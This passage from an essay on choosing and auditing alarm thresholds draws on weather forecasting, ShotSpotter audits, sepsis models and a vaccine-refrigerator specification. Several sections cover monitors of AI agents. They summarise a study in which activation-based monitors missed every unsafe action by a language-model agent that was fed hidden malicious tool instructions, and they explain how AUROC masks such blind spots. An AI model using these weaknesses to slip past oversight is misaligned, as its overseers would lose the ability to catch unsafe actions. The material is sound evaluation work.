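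A limit on false braking per mile would have to be strict to be useful. At one false hard braking per 100,000 miles, an owner who drives 12,000 miles a year would experience one about every eight years, but a fleet of 295,000 such cars, the number of Honda vehicles under investigation, would have about 97 a day. The limit would also need to specify how hard the braking must be to count and who decides whether it was false.

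### Scoring forecasters at a stated threshold

A weather service can build the tradeoff into how it scores its forecasters. If it wants a warning whenever the chance of the event exceeds $t$, it can give $t$ penalty points for a false alarm and $1-t$ for a miss. A forecaster who thinks the chance is $p$ expects $(1-p)t$ penalty points from warning and $p(1-t)$ from staying silent, so warning has the lower expected penalty exactly when $p$ is above $t$. The Fixed Risk Multicategorical (FIRM) score, which Robert Taggart and colleagues published in 2022, extends this idea to several warning levels.

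Finley's tornado forecasts from 1884, with 72 false alarms and 23 misses, show how much the stated threshold matters:

| Stated threshold | Finley's penalty | Penalty for never forecasting a tornado |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27.9 | 45.9 |
| 28% | 36.7 | 36.7 |
| 50% | 47.5 | 25.5 |

Scoring by overall accuracy is equivalent to using the bottom row, which explains why Finley scored lower than a forecaster who never predicted a tornado. For people who could protect themselves cheaply, Finley's forecasts were much better than no forecasts.

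Other scores set a threshold implicitly. The critical success index, a common measure in weather forecasting, divides hits by the total of hits, misses and false alarms. An extra warning raises the index only if the odds of the event are higher than the index. Finley's index was 23%, so an extra warning would have raised it only if the event's probability was above about 19%. For a forecaster with an index of 50%, the probability would have to be above 33%. Each kind of error does the public the same harm in both cases, but the index gives the better forecaster a reason to be more reluctant to warn.

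### Who should set the costs?

The people affected by false alarms often have no say in how much weight those alarms are given. Fahrenkrog-Petersen and colleagues also applied their cost model to UWV, the Dutch agency that pays unemployment benefits. Some people keep receiving benefits after finding a job, and an alarm would prompt an employee to investigate. The researchers set the extra cost of a needless investigation to zero because claimants can't leave UWV for a competitor.

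Zero may be right for the agency's accounts, but an investigation can include checks with the claimant's old and new employers, which could embarrass an honest person who has just started a job. If a check costs €50 and stops €1,000 in wrongful payments, the agency's own threshold is 5%. If a needless check also does €200 of harm to the claimant, the threshold should be 21%.

Lost trust gives an organization a selfish reason to avoid false alarms, but this reason disappears when people can't leave. An organization that counts only its own losses will therefore set the lowest threshold for the people least able to protect themselves. The braking rule has a similar effect. With a few exceptions, such as police vehicles and towing, manufacturers may not let drivers switch the system off, and it must be back on at each start. This protects pedestrians from drivers who would disable it, but drivers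 annoyed by false braking can put pressure on the manufacturer only by complaining or buying another brand.

Letting only the people who suffer false alarms decide how to weigh them against missed detections would be no better, since a driver might give too little weight to pedestrians. I would give the decision to a body that answers both to them and to the people harmed by missed detections. The supplier would provide the detection and false alarm rates for each possible threshold but would not make the decision, because it has a financial interest in the answer and usually knows less about the harm on either side.

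Compensation can bring the organization's interests closer to everyone else's. If UWV paid €200 after every needless investigation, its calculation would give the 21% threshold. This works only if the payment reflects the harm and people receive it. Compensation doesn't suit harms such as an armed police stop, for which a cap is more appropriate.

An average can also hide users who get far more than their share of false alarms. An average of one false alarm per user per year could mean that one user in 50 gets 50 a year and the rest get none. A limit on false alarms for each user would prevent this.

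### A model specification

A hypothetical hospital group has 40 vaccine refrigerators. At 10 p.m., software estimates the probability that each one will fail overnight and sends a technician to any whose probability is above the threshold. A visit costs the hospital $80, and the technicians and managers agree to count another $120 for the technician's lost rest. A failure spoils $5,000 of vaccines, and a visit prevents 80% of that loss.

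Suppose failures occur on 1 in 500 refrigerator-nights and the detector is as good as the one in the earlier examples. In 30 nights, there would be 2.4 failures on average. If technicians attend every call, the possible rules give:

| Basis for the threshold | Threshold | False alarms in 30 nights | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's $80 only | 2% | 11 | 83% |
| Full $200 | 5% | 5 | 74% |
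| Budget of four false alarms | 6.3% | 4 | 72% |

Counting the technicians' rest cuts the false alarms by more than half. The budget then raises the threshold a little further, which amounts to pricing a visit at about $250 instead of $200. The hospital can decide whether the lower burden on technicians is worth that difference. A short specification could read:

| Item | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Event | The refrigerator stays above 8°C for at least 30 minutes between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. A visit also counts as correct if two technicians agree that it prevented this. |
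| Unit | One refrigerator for one night, with one decision at 10 p.m. |
| Costs | $200 per visit, including $120 for lost rest, and $5,000 per failure. A visit prevents 80% of the loss. |
| Threshold | A calibrated probability of 5%, or higher if necessary to meet the budget. The starting value is 6.3%. |
| Budget | An average of no more than four false alarms per 30 nights across the group, and no more than two for any one technician. |
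| Expected compliance | Technicians attend 90% of calls within an hour. If attendance stays below 80% for three months, the panel reviews the system. |
| Conditions of use | Only refrigerator models in the test data, with a working sensor and normal power. In a heat wave or power cut, the budget does not apply and managers call in extra staff. If a sensor fails, the software reports that refrigerator as unmonitored. |
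| Who may change the threshold | A panel of the head pharmacist, a technician chosen by the other technicians and a patient-safety officer sets the costs and budget and publishes its reasons. The duty pharmacist may lower the threshold for one night and must record why. The supplier may change the raw score threshold only to keep the same probability after recalibration. |

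## How to audit a threshold in use

An auditor has to check whether a system like the one for the vaccine refrigerators meets its specification in practice. Counting alarms isn't enough, because people disagree about which alarms were false and missed events don't trigger alarms.

### What counts as a false alarm

The auditor should write down what counts as a false alarm before looking at any results. In *False alarms and close calls*, Barnes, Gruntfest and colleagues argued that warnings don't divide neatly into right and wrong. If a tornado touches down a mile outside the warned area, the forecaster recognized a real danger, and it would be odd to group that warning with one issued on a calm day. An auditor can record close calls separately and report the false alarm ratio with and without them. Neither figure will necessarily match what residents remember, as the Kyushu flood survey found.

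The choice of definition greatly changes the false alarm ratio for ShotSpotter, a system of microphones that locates possible gunfire. The vendor's staff review each sound before they alert the police. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* (June 2024) examined the 940 alerts that police answered in June 2023. Officers confirmed a shooting in 122 cases (13%), judged 47 alerts unfounded (5%) and couldn't confirm the other 771 (82%). The false alarm ratio is 5% if only the unfounded alerts count as false, and 87% if the unconfirmed ones count too.

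In Urgent Communications' *New York joins cities questioning ShotSpotter costs, benefits*, Tom Chittum, a vice president at the vendor, objected that an unconfirmed alert could still be a real shooting, because the people involved may have fled or collected the casings. That's a fair point, but it doesn't show how many of the 771 unconfirmed alerts were real shootings.

The Pittsburgh City Controller's *Department of Public Safety ShotSpotter System* (2025) uses a looser definition for the same product. It counts 63% of alerts as "productive," including those that police closed as needing no report. About 17% of alerts led to a report or an arrest, which is much closer to New York's 13%.

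The measured accuracy of a medical alarm also depends on how the condition is defined. Hospitals use several definitions of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested a model against three of them on 198,494 hospital visits. With the model tuned to balance hits against false positives, the share of correct alerts was 11.4%, 6.8% or 5.9%, depending on the definition.

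### Events that the alarm prevented

If a nurse treats a patient after an alert and the patient never deteriorates, the record shows an alert with no event. More effective treatment therefore makes the model look less accurate. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes such a model as a victim of its own success.

Suppose an alarm flags 500 of 10,000 patients, and 200 of the 500 would deteriorate without treatment. Staff prevent half of those cases. Only 100 of the 500 alerts (20%) then look correct in the record, although 200 (40%) were. If another 100 patients deteriorate without an alert, the hit rate appears to be 50% (100 of 200) when it is actually 67% (200 of 300).

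Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, derive a correction. Let $\Delta$ be the change in the overall event rate that the alarm causes, which is negative if it prevents events. Then

$$\text{true share of correct alerts} = \text{observed share} - \frac{\Delta}{\text{share of patients flagged}}.$$

In the example, $\Delta$ is −1% and the alarm flags 5% of patients, so the correction adds 20 percentage points to the observed 20%.

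Estimating $\Delta$ is the hard part, because nobody sees what would have happened without the alarm. Ansari and colleagues estimate it from the number of extra treatments and the effect of each. If the alarm led to 400 extra treatments and each lowered the patient's risk by 25 percentage points, it prevented 100 events. In simulations, their corrected figures stayed close to the true ones. Estimation is harder with real data, because doctors tend to treat the sickest patients, who may do worse than others even if the treatment helps.

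An audit can also count a false alarm as correct. A common definition of sepsis requires that a doctor ordered a culture and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both for a patient who doesn't need them, that patient can then meet the definition.

Running the alarm silently before launch avoids both errors, because nobody can respond to an alert they don't see. After launch, a hospital could withhold alerts from randomly chosen patients, but Ansari and colleagues warn that this may put those patients at risk once staff depend on the alarm. Under the refrigerator specification, a visit instead counts as correct if two technicians agree that it prevented a failure. This is practical, but technicians may be reluctant to admit that a 3 a.m. visit was unnecessary.

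### Finding the missed events

An auditor who checks only the alerts can greatly overestimate how well a threshold works. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* describes a live hospital test with 2,625 patients, in which 60% of the most urgent alerts were correct. But these alerts caught only 14% of the 86 deteriorations, so they missed about 74.

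Hospital staff usually notice when a patient deteriorates, even without an alert, but some other events stay hidden unless somebody looks for them. Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 sessions of an AI agent's work and flags 500, and reviewers confirm a problem in 200 of those. The reviewers then check a random tenth of the 9,500 unflagged sessions and find 10 more problems. This suggests that the monitor caught 200 problems and missed about 100, a hit rate of about 67%.

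The estimate is rough because it is based on 10 problems. The 95% interval is about 48 to 184 missed problems, which means a hit rate between 52% and 81%.

Reviewers can estimate the number of missed problems more precisely by sampling more heavily just below the threshold, where misses are likely to be common. Suppose 1,000 sessions near the threshold contain 80 of the missed problems and the other 8,500 contain 20. Reviewing 475 sessions from each group, instead of 950 at random, reduces the standard error from about 30 problems to about 20. In the estimate, each problem found near the threshold counts as about two, and each one found farther below counts as about 18. Reviewers still need to sample the low-scoring sessions, because a problem the monitor can't recognize will have a low score.

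New York had no such sample. Its contract with ShotSpotter set a target of 90% for

$$\frac{\text{alerts}}{\text{alerts}+\text{known missed shootings}}.$$

Every alert raises this score, even when no one fired a gun. In 2022 Manhattan had 1,518 alerts and 213 known misses, for a score of 88%. Another 400 false alerts would have raised it to 90%.

A more useful hit rate would include only confirmed shootings. In the two months of 2022 that the auditors checked, police confirmed 17% and 20% of alerts across the city. If police confirmed Manhattan's alerts at similar rates, the system detected 55% to 59% of the borough's known shootings.

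Even that detection rate is probably too high, because police learned about missed shootings only from 911 calls and patrols. Of the 122 confirmed shootings that ShotSpotter detected in June 2023, 33 had no 911 call. If people also failed to report that share of the missed shootings, ShotSpotter missed about 290 shootings in Manhattan instead of 213, and detected only about half of all shootings.

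Callers may also become a less reliable check. In Pittsburgh, 911 calls about gunfire fell by half after the city installed ShotSpotter, although gun-related incidents did not decrease significantly, according to Burdelski in *ShotSpotter hastens police response but has little impact on arrests, audit finds*. If residents now rely on the microphones to report gunfire, the shots that the microphones miss may go unreported.

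A city could check for misses without relying on callers. Independent reviewers could listen to a random sample of the sounds the vendor dismissed, and police could fire blanks at randomly chosen places to find out which shots the microphones miss. New York's comptroller, Brad Lander, later refused to register the contract's renewal, saying it gave the vendor no incentive to correct false positives (New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal*).

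### How many harmless cases a test needs

Suppose a specification limits the false positive rate to $\alpha$, and the auditor tests the system on $m$ independent harmless cases. If the true rate were exactly $\alpha$, the chance of seeing no false alarms would be $(1-\alpha)^m$. To be confident that the system meets the limit, the auditor needs this chance to be no more than some small number $\delta$, which gives

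$$m \ge \frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}.$$

For a 5% limit and 95% confidence, both $\alpha$ and $\delta$ are 0.05, and the answer is 58.4, so the auditor needs 59 cases. Stricter limits need many more:

| Limit on false positive rate | Harmless cases needed, if none causes an alarm |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These are minimums, and a test this small will fail many good systems. A system with a true rate of 1% would get through 59 cases without a false alarm only 55% of the time. With 208 cases, the auditor can allow up to five false alarms and still have 95% confidence in the 5% limit, and the same system would pass about 98% of the time. The auditor has to choose the number of cases in advance, because otherwise a supplier could keep adding cases until a bad system passed by luck.

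The cases must also be independent, and each must be a whole unit as the specification defines it. Forty refrigerators on one hot night may all give false alarms for the same reason, so they provide much less evidence than forty refrigerators on forty different nights.

The formula also works for missed events. If the reviewers had found no problems in their 950 unflagged sessions, they could have been 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of all unflagged sessions contained one. That would still allow up to 30 missed problems.

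### A high score with no detections

The same formula also gives the minimum number of cases needed to set a threshold. Gao (2026) used it in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* to test monitors that predict unsafe behavior from a language model's internal activity. Researchers usually judge such monitors by AUROC (the area under the ROC curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

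In one test, an AI agent attempted each task ten times, using tools whose output contained hidden malicious instructions. Gao set the thresholds using 100 cases with safe attempts, then tested the monitors on new cases. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.92 for individual attempts. In the bell-curve model, a detector with that AUROC catches about 64% of events at a 5% false positive rate. But at the threshold for a 5% limit, Gao's monitor caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent did something unsafe.

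Part of this gap may come from measuring AUROC on single attempts and false alarms on whole cases. AUROC can also hide a serious weakness because it averages over every possible threshold. If a few harmless cases score higher than almost all the dangerous ones, AUROC barely changes, but a threshold strict enough to avoid nearly all false alarms must be set above those few cases and therefore misses almost all the dangerous ones.

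Gao's main monitors gave false alarms in 18.7% to 20.0% of 75 test cases, at thresholds meant to limit false alarms to 10%. If the test cases had resembled the ones used to set the thresholds, the chance of a false alarm rate of 18.7% or higher would have been about 0.2%. The two sets of cases therefore almost certainly differed, and the statistical guarantee didn't apply to the test.

For another test, Gao had only 23 independent harmless cases, fewer than the 29 needed for even a 10% limit. No threshold qualified, so the monitors were effectively switched off. Their false positive rate was zero only because they never gave an alarm.

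The samples were small, as Gao acknowledges. The test included 38 unsafe cases, short of the study's minimum of 40, and although none were detected, the true detection rate could still be as high as 9%. The test also covered only one fairly small model and one kind of attack. On two other datasets, monitors that combined internal activity with other information caught 64% and 72% of dangerous cases at the 5% setting, so detecting none isn't typical even within this study.

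### A sepsis alarm in four health systems

The software company Epic sells hospitals a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using its second version. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested this version on 227,091 visits in four American health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). The researchers worked at hospitals that used the model, not for Epic.

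They compared the sites at whatever threshold gave a 60% hit rate. The last row of this table adds a stricter calculation, explained below:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score threshold | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False positive rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Flagged visits that involved sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
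| Hit rate if those count as misses | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

All four sites had tuned the model to their own patients, but the threshold needed to reach the same hit rate still ranged from 14 to 37. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss far more cases than it expected, or get far more false alarms.

The researchers left out patients who developed sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet, because Epic advises against using the model's scores for them. This exclusion is reasonable for judging the model's predictions, but for the hospital, a patient who gets no usable warning is a missed event. Counting these patients lowers Michigan's hit rate from 60% to 42%.

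The new version was better than the old one at every site. However, the study gives little evidence about whether the hospitals had chosen good thresholds, because the researchers picked the 60% hit rate themselves to make the sites comparable. An audit would have to start from the threshold each hospital actually uses and the consequences of its false alarms and missed cases.

Hospitals often mute repeated alerts to reduce the burden on staff. Muting can also hide correct alerts, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested the standard version of Epic's sepsis model, without local tuning, at three hospitals near Boston. The model's AUROC was 0.62 when they scored each prediction separately. When they simulated muting for eight hours after each alert, the AUROC fell to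 0.53, hardly better than guessing. They suggest that early false alarms silenced later alerts for patients who then developed sepsis.

### Checking for drift

The share of correct alerts can fall because the base rate has changed or because the detector has got worse. For example, with a hit rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 6%, a drop in the base rate from 4% to 2% lowers the share from 29% to 17%. If the hit rate and false positive rate haven't changed, the hospital only needs to recalibrate the probabilities, which will raise the score threshold. If the hit rate has fallen while the false positive rate stayed the same, the detector needs improving.

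Regulators encourage hospitals to monitor for drift but don't specify how, according to *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*. Dutta and colleagues calculated their model's performance every week for almost six months and detected no drift. AUROC alone would be a poor check because it can stay constant while the base rate and calibration both change, so they also tracked a measure that depends on the share of alerts that are correct.

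Calibration matters most near the threshold. Dutta and colleagues found an average gap of five percentage points between the model's scores, read as percentages, and how often sepsis occurred. Only 2.9% of visits involved sepsis, so with a gap that size, a doctor who read the score as a probability could be badly wrong. An auditor can check calibration near the threshold by counting the events among cases just above it. If 200 of these cases have an average estimated probability of 7%, about 14 should be events, and a count below 7 or above 21 would be a warning sign.

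Prevented events can look like drift too. If staff respond to more alerts and treat patients successfully, a smaller share of alerts will be followed by the predicted event. Recalibrating on those results would lower the estimated risk for patients like the ones the treatment saved. The auditor should find out whether staff have changed how they respond to alerts before adjusting the model.

### Who gets the false alarms

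Tuttle and colleagues' results show how unevenly false alarms can fall. They used a single threshold of 25 for everyone:

| Age | Visits with sepsis | Hit rate | False positive rate | Correct alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 0.7% | 35% | 0.8% | 23% |
| 34 to 69 | 2.7% | 59% | 8.9% | 16% |
| Over 69 | 7.0% | 67% | 32.2% | 14% |

The model was running silently, so nobody received its alerts, but the oldest group would have had about 2,340 false alarms and the youngest about 60, from similar numbers of visits. Some difference is appropriate, since sepsis is ten times as common in the older group. But an alert raises the estimated chance of sepsis only from 7% to 14% for an older patient, compared with 0.7% to 23% for a younger one. For older patients, the alert adds little to what a doctor could guess from their age.

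Requiring the same false positive rate in every group would mean a higher threshold for older patients, who would get fewer false alarms but more missed cases of a dangerous condition, so it would not necessarily be fairer. The auditor can instead report both kinds of error for each group, check that the probabilities are calibrated within each group, and let the body that set the relative weights of false alarms and missed cases decide whether the difference between groups is acceptable.

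One of the monitors in Gao's study had a false positive rate of 2.7% overall, within the 5% limit, but 14% on tasks that used the messaging program Slack. Those tasks had only two false alarms, so the 14% figure is very uncertain. Setting a separate 5% limit for each group of tasks requires at least 59 harmless cases per group.

### Measuring trust by what people do

An auditor should record how people behave as well as survey them about whether they trust the alarm. The most useful measures are how often and how quickly people respond, how often they override the system and how many switch it off.

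Each of these can mislead. New York police sent officers to all 940 ShotSpotter alerts in June 2023, but this 100% response rate reflects a dispatch policy, not trust. Officers arrived an average of 3 minutes 50 seconds after an alert and 5 minutes 28 seconds after a 911 call about shots outdoors, but this may be because alerts come with a precise location. A better sign of lost trust would be officers arriving later, or searching for less time, after a run of unconfirmed alerts.

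Response rates also rise if the least trusting users leave. If 600 of 1,000 people respond to an app's warnings and 200 of the others delete it, the response rate goes from 60% to 75% without any improvement in the warnings. The auditor should keep counting the people who left. The auditor also needs to check a sample of decisions, since a low override rate doesn't show whether people were paying attention. The same is true of a high approval rate for permission prompts.

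A faster response doesn't prove that the alarm helped. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* describes a study of sepsis alerts at five hospitals. After adjustment for other differences, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when staff confirmed an alert within three hours than when they didn't. But the study didn't randomize the response, and staff may have confirmed alerts sooner for patients who were easier to diagnose and treat.

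### Separating the cry-wolf effect from good judgment

If staff ignore more alerts after a hospital lowers its threshold, they may have lost trust in the alarm, or they may have noticed that the new alerts are based on weaker evidence. Comparing overall response rates can't distinguish the two.

An auditor can compare how staff respond to equally strong alerts under different thresholds. Suppose 20 wards use a threshold of 10%, and the hospital lowers it to 5% in ten of them, chosen at random. The auditor looks only at alerts with a probability above 10%, which both groups receive. If staff respond to 72% of these in the unchanged wards but 60% in the others, the added alerts below 10% have reduced the response to the stronger ones.

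Even this difference could be reasonable if staff can't tell a strong alert from a weak one, because the average alert has become less reliable. The hospital can test this by displaying the probability with every alert in both groups. If the difference disappears, staff were probably making a sensible judgment with too little information. If it remains, distrust is a more likely explanation, but staff may also lack time to answer the extra alerts, so the auditor should check whether the response is just as low in quiet hours.

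Testing for a cry-wolf effect this way requires a lot of data. Reliably detecting a fall in the response rate from 50% to 45% takes about 1,560 strong alerts in each group, and detecting a fall to 48% takes about 9,800. These figures assume that responses are independent, but staff on the same ward influence each other, so the real numbers would be higher. A small hospital could easily miss an effect of the size that the tornado studies suggest.

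Balcarcel and colleagues recommend trials that randomize whole units or hospitals, although they note that these are expensive, slow, and sometimes unethical. A staggered change is often easier to justify. Every ward eventually gets the new threshold, in random order, and the wards still waiting serve as the comparison. The hospital should test only thresholds that its experts consider reasonable, and someone outside the project should be able to stop the test if missed events increase.

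For a dam siren or a tsunami warning, even a staggered test of a higher threshold would be hard to defend, because events are so rare that the harm would go unseen until a disaster. An agency could still randomize what it tells people after a false alarm, such as whether it explains the cause, and measure how many respond to the next announced drill. This test withholds no warnings, though a drill is a poor substitute for a real emergency.
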